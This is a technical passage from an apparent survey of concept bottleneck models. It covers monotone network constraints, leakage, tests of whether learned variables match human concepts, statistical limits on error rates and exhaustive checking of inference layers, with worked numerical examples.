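Most of these routes need concept labels at some point, even if only to name the concepts. Labelling every finding in Koh and colleagues' x-ray study, for example, takes more than 360,000 judgements. A developer can reduce the number of labels needed by choosing examples carefully, for instance by training several models with high label accuracy and asking experts about the concepts on which the models disagree. Models that agree may still be wrong, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

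Many developers now use labels from models trained on images and text. Debole and colleagues compared labels from three such models with existing human annotations on three image datasets. Each cell in the table gives precision (the share of the model's labels that were correct), then recall (the share of true labels the model found).

| Labelling model | Generated objects | Celebrity faces | Birds |
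|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Grounding DINO was nearly as good as the annotators on birds and poor on the other two datasets. All three models did worst on simple coloured shapes, which a person would find easiest. Debole and colleagues suggest that the models had rarely seen such artificial images in training.

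A model can make good final predictions even when its concept labels are bad. On the generated objects, a bottleneck model trained on CLIP's scores had an F1 of 0.96 for its predictions but scored only 0.31 on a measure of how well its concept scores rank images. The standard bottleneck model, trained on the human annotations, scored 0.99 on both. Guessing normally scores 0.5 on the ranking measure, so 0.31 is hard to interpret, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

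A developer who trains on machine-made labels can prove agreement only with the labelling model. To check whether those labels match human concepts, an expert should label a random sample. The developer should report agreement for each concept separately, since a high average can hide one concept whose labels are usually wrong. Debole and colleagues tested models that were inexpensive to run in early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Label quality also depends heavily on the images, as the table shows, so the sample should come from the developer's own data.

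## Constraints built into the architecture

Identifiability results depend on how well a model fits its data. A designer can also restrict what the model can compute, so that a property holds for every setting of the weights, whatever data it is trained on. For example, she can ensure that a failure score never falls as thermal stress rises.

### Why non-negative weights make a network monotone

Suppose each layer of a neural network computes φ(Wx + b), where x is a list of inputs, W a matrix of weights, b a list of constants and φ an activation function applied to each entry. Suppose also that no weight is negative and that φ never decreases. Take two inputs, x and x′, where every entry of x′ is at least as large as the matching entry of x. Then

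(Wx′ + b) − (Wx + b) = W(x′ − x) ≥ 0,

because every term in the sum is a product of two non-negative numbers. Applying φ preserves the order, so the layer's outputs for x′ are at least as large as those for x. These outputs are the inputs to the next layer, where the same argument applies, and so on up to the final output. The same reasoning shows that any composition of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing.

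For example, a network with two hidden neurons might compute a failure score from stress s and degradation d:

h₁ = max(0, 2s + d − 1), h₂ = max(0, s + 3d − 4), score = h₁ + 0.5h₂.

At s = 1 and d = 1, the neurons output 2 and 0, so the score is 2. Raising s to 2 changes their outputs to 4 and 1, and the score rises to 4.5. If the weight were −3 instead of 0.5, the same increase in s would lower the score from 2 to 1.

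Training can't break the constraint if the network stores an unrestricted number for each weight and uses its absolute value or square. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes this standard method. If the score should fall as a concept rises, the designer reverses the sign of that input. If she has no view about how vibration should affect the score, she can pass it through an ordinary network and feed the result to the monotone one. The score still never falls as stress rises if vibration stays the same.

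Composition is especially useful in forecasting. De Felice and colleagues suggest building the steps that carry concepts forward from modules whose properties survive composition. If one update of thermal stress is non-decreasing, so are 30 updates in a row. The engineer can also guarantee that thermal damage never decreases by computing the next value as s + max(0, r), where s is the current value and r is the output of any network. These properties hold throughout a long forecast, even if a variable's match with its concept decays.

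### Monotone in the wrong quantity

The proof applies to the numbers that the layer receives, regardless of what they represent. Suppose the encoder has reversed "overheating", giving 0.1 for a hot machine and 0.9 for a cool one. The inference layer computes a failure probability of σ(4z − 2), where z is the encoder's value and σ is the logistic function. This probability always increases with z, as the engineer required, but the hot machine gets a 17% chance of failure and the cool one 83%.

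With a single concept, such a model would fit the failure labels badly, so training would tend to correct the reversal. Training may not correct it when there are several concepts. The layer might give "overheating" a weight of zero and get the same information from a unit called "vibration". The model's failure predictions could then be accurate and its weights non-negative, although both names would be wrong.

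The guarantee can extend to the raw data when the data have a meaningful order, as temperature readings do. If the encoder is also a monotone network, the failure score never falls when a reading rises, whatever the variables in between represent. The guarantee can't extend to x-ray pixels, because a brighter pixel doesn't mean a larger bone spur.

### Linear and additive layers

In a linear layer, raising a concept by one always changes the score by that concept's weight, whatever the values of the other concepts. An additive layer applies a curve to each concept instead of a weight, so a concept's effect can level off or reverse but still can't depend on another concept. It fails on the exclusive-or of the two thermometers just as a linear layer does, because a curve over a yes-or-no concept has only two points and so acts as a weight.

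Some designs keep the linear form but let the weights vary with the input. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, compute

ŷ = a + π₁(x)z₁ + … + πₙ(x)zₙ,

where the designer chooses the features z and a neural network produces new coefficients π for each input x. The contributions are guaranteed to add up to the score, but the coefficients need not be sensible. On generated images of shapes, one version classified accurately while its coefficients picked out the relevant pixels hardly better than chance. Other versions, with a part better suited to images, did much better, but that is a measured result.

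Lobet and Chiaromonte use pixels as features and criticise earlier models that applied such coefficients to learned concepts, because opaque networks then produce both the coefficients and the concepts. The coefficients are also a side channel, because if a concept is always present, the network can encode any information about the input in that concept's coefficient.

### How flexible a monotone network can be

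If a network with non-negative weights uses the popular ReLU activation, max(0, x), it can represent only convex functions, in which each extra unit of stress adds at least as much degradation as the one before. This rules out more than the designer intends, including wear that rises quickly and then levels off.

An older solution uses activations that flatten at both ends, such as the logistic function. Networks with these activations can approximate any monotone function over a limited range, but they are harder to train and their output has a ceiling. For example, a forecast of accumulated wear would eventually stop rising even if the machine kept running.

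Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough to fit any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points if the activations flatten on alternating sides. ReLU is flat on the left, and its mirror image, min(0, x), is flat on the right. Combining them lets the function's slope increase in some places and decrease in others.

The proof has a surprising consequence. With ReLU in every layer, weights that are all zero or negative work where non-negative weights fail. Each such layer reverses the order of its inputs, so an even number of layers restores it, and the sign changes on either side of a ReLU turn it into its mirror image. Sartor and colleagues also propose a layer that needs no restriction on its weights. It splits W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and computes

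W⁺φ(x) + W⁻φ(−x) + b.

The first term rises with x. In the second, φ(−x) falls as x rises, and the negative weights turn this fall into a rise.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) presents a different design, a network that takes the minimum of several branches, each of which applies a monotone function to the largest of several numbers. The paper proves that this network can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes, on inputs between 0 and 1, as closely as desired. It uses the network to certify the safety of physical systems. Monotonicity reduces the computation needed for checking because the function's largest value over a range is always at the range's upper corner.

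These theorems establish that a suitable network exists. They don't say that it will be small or that training will find it.

Lattice networks are built from lookup tables. For two concepts with values between 0 and 1, a lattice stores an output for each of the four corners and interpolates between them. It is monotone in a concept if the stored output never falls when that concept goes from 0 to 1 and the other stays fixed. An engineer can check four numbers, but a lattice over ten concepts has 1,024, so deep lattice networks combine many small tables instead, which makes the model somewhat harder to read.

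In the comparison by Sartor and colleagues, a deep lattice network diagnosed heart disease with 86% accuracy, against 94% for their own network. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the figures were 67.9% and 69.5%. Every model in the comparison was supposed to guarantee monotonicity, so the results don't show how the constraint affects accuracy.

### Constraints and penalties

A designer can instead add a penalty to the training loss whenever the model's slope is negative. Sartor and colleagues point out that such penalties usually apply only at the training examples. Suppose the engineer's data contain the stress levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the model learns

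f(s) = s + 0.3 sin(2πs).

The slope is positive at all four levels, so the penalty is zero. But between s = 0.4 and s = 0.6 the predicted degradation falls from 0.58 to 0.42. An encoder that outputs continuous stress values could easily produce inputs in this range. It is possible to prove that a trained model has no such dips, but the proof can take a lot of computation.

A penalty is better than a hard constraint when the designer is unsure the constraint is correct, because strong evidence in the data can outweigh the penalty. The ban on a negative weight for "has knees" was a hard constraint, so the weight could not be negative even if the data supported it. An author who uses a penalty should report how often the model violates the constraint.

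### Learned rules

Logic rules can express combinations that linear layers can't. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) introduces a model in which a neural network computes a rule for each input and then evaluates it on the predicted truth values of the concepts. An engineer can read the rule behind any prediction but can't check all the rules in advance, because the next input may produce a new one.

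The model in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot et al., 2024) instead learns a fixed set of rules, called a memory. For each input, a neural network selects one of these rules, and the model evaluates it on the predicted concepts. Any property that holds for every rule therefore holds for every prediction.

Suppose the memory contains "failure if overheating" and "failure if vibration". Both rules predict failure when both concepts are present and no failure when both are absent, so the engineer can rely on the prediction in these two cases. If only one concept is present, the prediction depends on which rule the network selects. The selection step acts as a side channel because it can use information from the input that neither concept contains. It also lets the model represent any yes-or-no classification, which Debot and colleagues count as an advantage. Authors should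 report which concept values give the same prediction under every rule.

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) applies the idea to the concepts themselves. The encoder predicts a few concepts, and learned rules define the rest in terms of them. The rules form a graph without loops, which a user can inspect. The model selects rules partly by using an unnamed vector computed from the input, so here too the rules alone don't determine the result.

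### Concept graphs and masks

When concepts form a graph without loops, editing one can affect only the concepts downstream of it. If the arrows run from overheating to thermal stress to degradation, correcting thermal stress updates degradation but does not change overheating. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a graph intended to represent real causes and effects. The architecture guarantees that the model follows the arrows, but not that the arrows are right. If the designer had reversed the arrow between thermal stress and degradation, the model would follow that too. Only experiments or background knowledge can justify the graph.

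*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents CREAM, a model whose designer draws a graph of permitted influences without having to claim that they are causal. CREAM sets the weight on every forbidden connection to zero. In one task, classifying pictures of clothing, the class "T-shirt" may depend on the concept "tops" but not on "shoes", so changing the score for "shoes" has no direct effect on the score for "T-shirt", whatever the other weights are.

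The guarantee is narrower for connections between concepts. CREAM connects concepts through hidden vectors computed from the image, and any of these vectors can contain information about any part of the image. The masks control which vectors reach a concept but not what the vectors encode. Editing "clothes" also doesn't automatically update "tops". To update it, the model has to recover the hidden value of "clothes" from the edited concept, which in the simplest version requires each concept to have a single hidden number instead of a vector.

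Kalampalikis and colleagues describe CREAM as, to their knowledge, the first leakage-free bottleneck framework that passes on continuous scores. They measure leakage as any accuracy above that of a classifier given the true concepts. On clothing images with eight concepts, that classifier was 60% accurate. A version of CREAM with masks only between concepts reached 90%, so it must have leaked. Adding masks between concepts and classes reduced its accuracy to 57%.

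That is a large effect, but masks don't make leakage impossible. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, but the encoder could distinguish them by giving them "tops" scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, as with the heart scores. If t is that score, the model can give the three classes scores of 0, 100t − 75 and 200t − 160, respectively. The correct class then always has the highest score, although each class score depends only on "tops", as the graph requires. Measurements indicate that the trained model did not do this. An accuracy below 60% doesn't rule out leakage either, because other errors can hide it.

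### Ways to restore accuracy

De Felice and colleagues list three established ways to recover accuracy when the concepts leave out information the task needs, each of which weakens a different part of the guarantee.

| Addition | What it weakens | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Residual path: the input also reaches the output directly | The output no longer depends only on the concepts | The effect of editing a concept while the residual stays fixed |
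| Concept embedding: a vector replaces each concept's single score | The vector can contain much more than its concept, and "increasing" has no obvious meaning for it | A separate score for each concept that people can read |
| Unsupervised concepts: extra units without labels | Some of the variables behind the output have no established meaning | The form of the inference layer, such as linear or monotone |

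Suppose the failure score is 3 × overheating + r(x), where r is a residual network and x is a run of readings. If the engineer changes overheating from 0 to 1 and keeps x the same, the score rises by 3. But when she compares two machines, the overheating one can have the lower score because r(x) differs between them. She can still predict how correcting the overheating value will change the score, but that value doesn't explain the whole prediction.

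CREAM has an optional residual path. To stop the model from relying on it too much, Kalampalikis and colleagues randomly switch it off during training, about 80% of the time by default. They also measure how much of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts and recommend keeping this share above half.

Even if the residual path contributes little on average, the model can depend on it entirely in particular cases. If the "tops" score does not leak, the concept part of the model cannot distinguish T-shirts from pullovers, so only the residual path can. On bird photographs, CREAM's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed up to 55% of the concepts. They present this as a strength, and it is one for accuracy, but it also makes high accuracy a poor indicator of how much the model uses its concepts.

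### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

De Felice and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is overstated. They cite bottleneck models that matched opaque ones and argue that embeddings and residual paths can restore full flexibility while preserving interpretability. They add that in many applications it is unclear whether deep learning's reported gains reflect real generalisation or overfitting to benchmarks. Barbiero and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the De Felice paper, are less optimistic in their workshop paper. They also report that interpretable models now perform comparably to opaque ones, but conclude that concept-based models are often weak classifiers when their inference layers are linear and behave arbitrarily when those layers are deep.

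Kalampalikis and colleagues report accuracies, in per cent, that help explain the disagreement. The "smiling" task is to predict from seven facial attributes whether a celebrity is smiling.

| Model | Clothing, 8 concepts | Clothing, 11 concepts | Birds | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 92.7 | 92.7 | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 60.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
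| Standard bottleneck | 91.2 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 79.3 |
| CREAM without residual path | 57.1 | 92.3 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| CREAM with residual path | 92.4 | 92.4 | 72.9 | 80.9 |

Without its residual path, CREAM is only 0.4 points less accurate than the opaque network when it uses 11 clothing concepts, which fully determine the class. With only eight clothing concepts, it is more than 35 points less accurate, because those concepts don't distinguish all the classes. It is 3.8 points less accurate than the opaque network on birds and 2.2 points more accurate on smiling.

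*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar pattern. On four datasets based on causal networks, the accuracy of its model and of a standard linear bottleneck was within half a percentage point of an opaque network's. On celebrity faces, the linear bottleneck scored 71.1% and the opaque network 75.0%. A model with concept embeddings closed nearly all of that gap, scoring 74.7%. The embeddings did not help on birds, where the embedding model scored 56.2%, the linear bottleneck 56.8% and the opaque network 60.3%.

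De Felice and colleagues are therefore right that a model with named concepts need not be much less accurate. But they go too far in saying that embeddings and residual paths preserve interpretability, and in their own guidelines they place these additions on the "non-interpretable path". Guaranteeing that the output depends only on what the named concepts mean can make a model much less accurate, and how much accuracy is lost depends mainly on what the concepts leave out.

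The standard bottleneck scored 91.2% on the first clothing task, 31 points above what a linear classifier achieved with the true concepts, so much of that accuracy came from leakage. Without this comparison, the score could be mistaken for evidence that interpretability barely reduces accuracy. Papers that report no loss of accuracy should therefore also report how well the same kind of inference layer does with the true concepts. The comparison can't always rule out leakage. On birds, the true concepts give 100%, so even a model with leakage couldn't score higher.

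## Testing what a variable encodes

Constraints on an inference layer don't determine what its inputs mean, so a developer who claims that a model's variables match human concepts has to test the match. She should start with tests that use labelled data she already has and, if the model passes, move on to tests that need new data or human raters.

### Matching variables to concepts

If the variables have no names, she first has to find out which variable goes with which concept. Bortolotti and colleagues do this on test data. They calculate the correlation between each variable and each concept, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two rise and fall together. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Suppose the engineer's model has three variables with these correlations:

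| | Overheating | Thermal stress | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Z₂ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Z₃ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The Hungarian algorithm pairs Z₁ with thermal stress, Z₂ with overheating and Z₃ with vibration, for a total of 2.35, the highest of the six possible pairings. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) uses a simpler method that repeatedly takes the best remaining pair. Here it would start with the largest number, which is for Z₁ and overheating, and then pair Z₂ with thermal stress and Z₃ with vibration, for a total of 1.90.

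After pairing variables with concepts, the developer compares each variable with its concept's labels and computes an accuracy or F1 score. On generated scenes of simple objects, Bortolotti and colleagues tested three models that all scored 0.99 for their final labels. After matching, their concept scores were between 0.19 and 0.25, even though one of the models had been given the correct rule. A separate collapse score measures how far a model merges different concepts, which can help explain a low concept score. On the odd-or-even task, the model that scored 0.07 for its concepts had a collapse of 0.80, so it had merged most of the digits. Another model scored 0.49 with a collapse of 0.01, which means it kept the digits apart but often gave them the wrong codes.

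The pairing is only the best one available. In the table, Z₁ is named "thermal stress" even though it correlates more strongly with overheating, so the developer should look at all the correlations, not just those for the chosen pairs. If the variables already have names, she should check that the matching assigns the same ones. For yes-or-no and numerical concepts, she should match on the absolute value of the correlation and record its sign, or she may overlook a variable that encodes its concept in reverse.

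Some summary scores don't show that Z₁ correlates strongly with two concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines the mean correlation coefficient as the average of each concept's highest correlation with any variable. Here that gives (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70)/3 = 0.80, although the first two values both come from Z₁. Mueller and colleagues also found that changing an internal feature of a language model often affected several concepts, even when the feature tracked only one. A correlation can therefore identify a promising variable, but it can't show that the variable responds to nothing else.

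### Changing one factor at a time

To find out what else a variable responds to, the developer can hold one factor fixed and change the others. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, introduced a measure for this called post-interventional disagreement, or PIDA. In the version that Marconato and colleagues use, it is

PIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ | gᵢ, g₋ᵢ) = d(p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ ← gᵢ)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ ← gᵢ, G₋ᵢ ← g₋ᵢ))).

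Here Gᵢ is the factor held fixed, G₋ᵢ are the other factors, and Mⱼ is the model's variable. The notation "do" means setting a factor to a value rather than waiting for that value to occur. The formula measures the distance d between the variable's distribution when only Gᵢ is set and its distribution when the other factors are set too.

Suppose the engineer's variable is Z = stress × (1 + 0.2 × vibration), where vibration is 0 or 1 and is present in half of all runs. If d is the difference between averages, the test gives:

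| Stress fixed at | Average Z, vibration as usual | Z, vibration off | Z, vibration on | Largest PIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |

EMPIDA is the average of the last column, weighted by how often each value of the fixed factor occurs. If the four stress levels are equally common, it is 0.15. Holding vibration fixed and changing stress gives 1.65, so Z is much closer to a measure of stress than of vibration. Z is still not disentangled, because that requires an EMPIDA of exactly zero for at least one factor.

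The average can make a serious fault look small. If 50% of runs have no stress, 30% mild, 19% moderate and 1% severe, EMPIDA falls to about 0.07, although vibration still shifts Z by 0.3 at the level the engineer cares about most. She should also report the worst value for each stress level. She should divide by the variable's range too, because the same fault in a variable that runs from 0 to 30 would give a PIDA ten times as large.

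Some faults leave EMPIDA at zero. A variable that puts stress levels in the wrong order still depends only on stress, so the developer also needs to plot the variable's average against the concept and check that it always rises. Comparing averages can also miss an effect. A variable might always be 2 when there is no vibration, and either 1 or 3 with equal probability when there is, so its average is 2 in both cases. For this reason, Marconato and colleagues allow d to be a distance between whole distributions.

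The developer can easily set factors directly in generated images, but not in patients. Suter and colleagues show how to estimate PIDA from ordinary labelled data if the factors don't cause one another. If no hidden cause links the factors, the developer can select the examples in which stress is 3. If a hidden cause does link them, she has to adjust for it. Suppose that 90% of severely stressed machines vibrate, compared with half of all machines. Z averages 3.54 among the severe cases, but weighting the vibrating and still machines equally gives the correct value of 3.3.

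This correction needs examples of every combination. If every severely stressed machine in the data vibrates, the data can't show what Z would be for one that doesn't. The assumption about causes also excludes some of the engineer's concepts, since overheating causes thermal stress.

### Breaking the usual correlations

A developer can fill these gaps by making examples in which one concept appears without another that usually accompanies it, then repeating the matching and the one-factor test on them. The engineer could heat a machine without letting it vibrate, but a blue jay with a yellow crown is harder to find.

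Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, generated images of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator prompted for that bird tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated the target bird alongside a bird that naturally has the new attribute, and made the two images share information early in the process. They discarded the second image, filtered the results with another model and had people check a sample. The final set has 38,400 images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of species and attribute.

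Bottleneck models trained on the original bird data could not reliably recognise the substituted attributes, and neither could several leading models trained on images and text. In one error that may help explain why, a bottleneck model given the blue jay with the yellow crown predicted a blue crown and the exact set of attributes that belongs to blue jays. It had apparently recognised the species and supplied its typical attributes, which the labelling of the original bird data would allow.

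The images are synthetic, so flaws in them could explain some of the errors. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting the test to 33 species that a separate classifier always recognised in generated images. They also dropped any attribute that human annotators judged to be correctly drawn in fewer than 90% of the images they checked.

Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject. They made pairs such as positive sentiment and science occur together in training, then tested on separate sentences that broke the correlation. The scores of probes trained on concept labels fell only when the training correlation exceeded 0.5. Developers should therefore report how strongly their concepts were correlated in training, since a test on similarly correlated data can't separate them.

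*Measuring What Matters* argues that a finding from synthetic data should carry over to a real task that shares the mechanism behind the finding. However, it warns that absolute accuracies on synthetic data may be too high, and that synthetic results should complement validation on real data, not replace it.

### Prototypes that people can inspect

The tests so far show how a variable behaves, but not what the model treats as evidence for it. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, ICML 2026) builds that evidence into the model. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as a person's hair or nose. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, which are example image parts, and assigns that part the concepts of the prototypes it most resembles. A final layer computes the output from these concepts.

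A user can read all the prototypes in a table, where each row has an image and a list of concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", the model predicts red when a part is similar enough to one of them. Halfway through training, the nearest real image part replaces each learned prototype, so that people see recognisable pictures. The model also computes each prototype's internal vector from its picture, so the vector can't hold information that isn't in the picture.

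Accuracy was close to that of a standard bottleneck, as this table of percentages shows. Concept accuracy here weights the presence and absence of a concept equally.

| Dataset | Concepts, standard | Concepts, prototypes | Task, standard | Task, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coloured digits | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Celebrity faces | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Birds | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

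To test whether people could repair a misaligned model, Colamonaco and colleagues relabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes then showed one digit and carried the label of another. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test data from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A standard bottleneck can't be repaired this way because it has no labelled prototypes.

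This is an advantage, but there is little evidence that people can verify alignment this way. Colamonaco and colleagues show example rows in which the concepts are recognisable, but report no user study. A wrong digit is much easier to spot than a wrong medical finding. People would have to check 30 prototypes in the digit model, 120 in the face model and 350 in the bird model. The bird model also treats the whole photograph as a single part, so its prototypes can't show which part of the bird counts as evidence.

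The definition depends on both the examples in the table and the neural network that computes which new images resemble them, so a user who checks every row still sees only part of it. A prototype of blond hair might look correct while the network matches new images to it by their brightness, in which case dark hair under a strong light would count as blond. The developer still has to test the similarity measure, for example by changing the lighting and keeping the hair the same.

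### Locating concepts in medical images

In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (May 2026), Fang, Xu and colleagues train an image generator on medical images and predict concepts from the numbers that control its output. To find which pixels are evidence for a concept, they shift those numbers in the direction that strengthens or weakens the concept, generate a new image and subtract the reconstruction of the original. They repeat this with shifts of different sizes and keep the pixels that change most consistently. The method doesn't need labels marking where findings appear in the images.

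The experiments used 3,611 skin images with seven concepts related to melanoma, and 224,316 chest x-rays with 14 kinds of abnormality. The average F1 score for the concepts was 63% on skin and 39% on x-rays, about the same as the best earlier concept models. A standard bottleneck also scored 39% on the x-rays. Concept scores this low can't support a strong claim of alignment, even if the maps are precise.

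Fang and colleagues say that their maps are the most accurate and fine-grained of those they compared, but they support this only with example pictures. They report no evaluation by clinicians and no measure of overlap with regions marked by experts, although the skin dataset includes such annotations. They also acknowledge that a large shift can change features that usually accompany the concept, while a small one may change too little to see.

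### The right region and the right meaning

Even if the maps were perfect and always highlighted where a doctor would look, the variable could still have the wrong meaning. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies a photograph of a red sports car as positive. Highlighting the car's pixels doesn't show whether the model responded to its being a car, being red or being sporty. Similarly, a map for "bone spur" could highlight the edge of the knee joint because of a spur, a narrow joint space or a surgical screw.

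A location map is more informative when it highlights the wrong region than when it highlights the right one. If the map for "bone spur" highlights a hospital's name in the corner of the x-ray, and the map is faithful to the model, the variable responds to something other than spurs. Location maps are therefore better for finding faults than for proving that a variable matches a human concept.

To test what the variable means, the developer has to change what is inside the region. She could remove the spur and leave everything else alone, then add a screw without the spur. The variable should respond only to the spur. Fang and colleagues' generator could help here, because it produces a complete image with the concept strengthened. A radiologist who hadn't been told the concept could then describe what had changed. If the radiologist described a larger spur, that would support the variable's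 name far better than a highlighted joint would.

### Asking human raters

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) reports a large study of this kind, but with unnamed features from six vision models. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature. Some then clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new image, and others described it in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

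The scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. People were most confident about the features of a model called DINOv2, even though it had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between descriptions. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to understanding, so a developer shouldn't rely only on asking users whether a concept makes sense to them.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual multiple-choice test, in which people see examples of a feature and choose which of two new images also activates it. When the researchers replaced the examples with images that carried almost no information about the feature, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could apparently rule out the wrong answer without understanding the feature. Similar shortcuts could affect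 other tests with fixed options, such as one in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) where users look for the one image in five that doesn't belong.

Free descriptions avoid this problem. *ConEx* (2026) asks participants to describe each recognisable concept in one or two words. It then measures how similar the descriptions are within each concept and how much they differ between concepts. Both comparisons are useful because participants who called every concept "bird" would agree perfectly without telling any of them apart.

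If a variable already has a name, raters can check the name directly. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) shows people images that its method has labelled with a concept and asks whether they show that concept. It also asks whether one concept is an example of another, and for this question a control group sees randomly chosen names, to measure how often people agree with a name that has no connection to the model. Raters who see only images labelled with the concept can't find the ones the model missed, so the developer should also include images that the model has marked as lacking the concept.

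She should also ask the model's intended users to predict the variable's value. If they know only the name "thermal stress" and can say which of two new runs will get the higher value, they understand the name as the model uses it. If their predictions fail even though the variable agrees with the concept labels, the problem may be the name or the labels.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the developer tests a variable on 3,000 independent cases and finds no errors. If its true error rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

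p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If the error rate were above 0.1%, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance, so she can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.1%. For clean results on other test sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A single error among the 3,000 cases raises the limit to about 0.16%. If she wants 95% confidence for ten concepts at once, all with clean results, the limit for each is about 0.18%.

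The cases have to be independent. If the 3,000 x-rays come from 100 patients with 30 images each, an error on one image may recur on the patient's other images. If we count patients instead of images, the limit is about 3%, and it applies to the share of patients with at least one error.

A low overall limit can also hide a weak result for rare values. If 1% of the cases have severe thermal stress, the developer has tested that level only 30 times. Even with no errors, the error rate for severe stress could be as high as 9.5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, she would need 3,000 severe cases without an error.

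The result holds only for the distribution she drew the cases from. A perfect score on ordinary birds would put no limit on the error rate for blue jays with yellow crowns. The result also depends on what she counts as an error, and comparing rounded values with labels doesn't count leakage. She also needs cases that she hasn't used to choose or adjust the model. If she keeps changing the model until it makes no errors on one test set, the calculation no longer applies, and she has to collect new cases.

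## Testing and proving what a mechanism does

A developer can test a variable only on a sample of inputs, because nobody can list every possible x-ray. The inference layer is easier to check because its inputs are a few named concepts. With ten yes-or-no concepts, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and a computer can run the layer on all of them almost instantly.

### Checking every combination

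The same check is infeasible on raw inputs. A 10-by-10 image with only black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible versions, and checking them all at a billion images per second would take about 40 trillion years. Barbiero and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a model at its concepts. If the output depends on the input only through the concepts, a table of the inference layer's outputs describes everything the layer can do.

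Such a table can expose a rule that is wrong only on cases missing from the training data. Suppose the engineer's two thermometers indicate a sensor fault when exactly one of them shows overheating, but her data include no cases where only the second one does. A linear layer learns the score 4x₁ − 4x₂ − 2 and predicts a fault when the score is positive.

| x₁, x₂ | In the training data | Score | Prediction | Correct answer |
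|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | −2 | no fault | no fault |
| 1, 0 | yes | 2 | fault | fault |
| 1, 1 | yes | −2 | no fault | no fault |
| 0, 1 | no | −6 | no fault | fault |

The layer gets every training example right and would do equally well on test data from the same source, so the error appears only in the last row.

The engineer notices this error because she knows the correct answer for the last row. She won't read all 1,024 rows, but a program can check them against a constraint. If the failure score should never fall when a concept changes from no to yes, the program compares each pair of rows that differ in only one concept. Ten concepts require 5,120 comparisons, which are enough because changing several concepts from no to yes is equivalent to changing them one at a time.

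Each extra concept doubles the number of rows in the table. Thirty concepts give about a billion rows, which is still manageable, but the 112 bird attributes give far too many. But if the architecture limits each output to five attributes, 32 rows per output are enough.

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* applies exhaustive checking to its fixed set of learned rules, and the property being checked must hold whichever rule the neural network selects. Suppose the rules are "yes if c₁" and "yes if c₁ and not c₂". A program tries both rules on all four combinations of the concepts and finds that none of the eight cases gives a "yes" without c₁. On celebrity photographs with 12 concepts, the researchers used this check to verify that their model never predicts wavy hair for a person it has marked as bald, since every rule that can predict wavy hair includes "not bald".

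If one of the learned rules always predicted wavy hair, the check on baldness would fail, because that rule would predict wavy hair for bald people too. The check is conservative, since it would reject the model even if the network never selected that rule for a bald person.

### Proving a property of a trained layer

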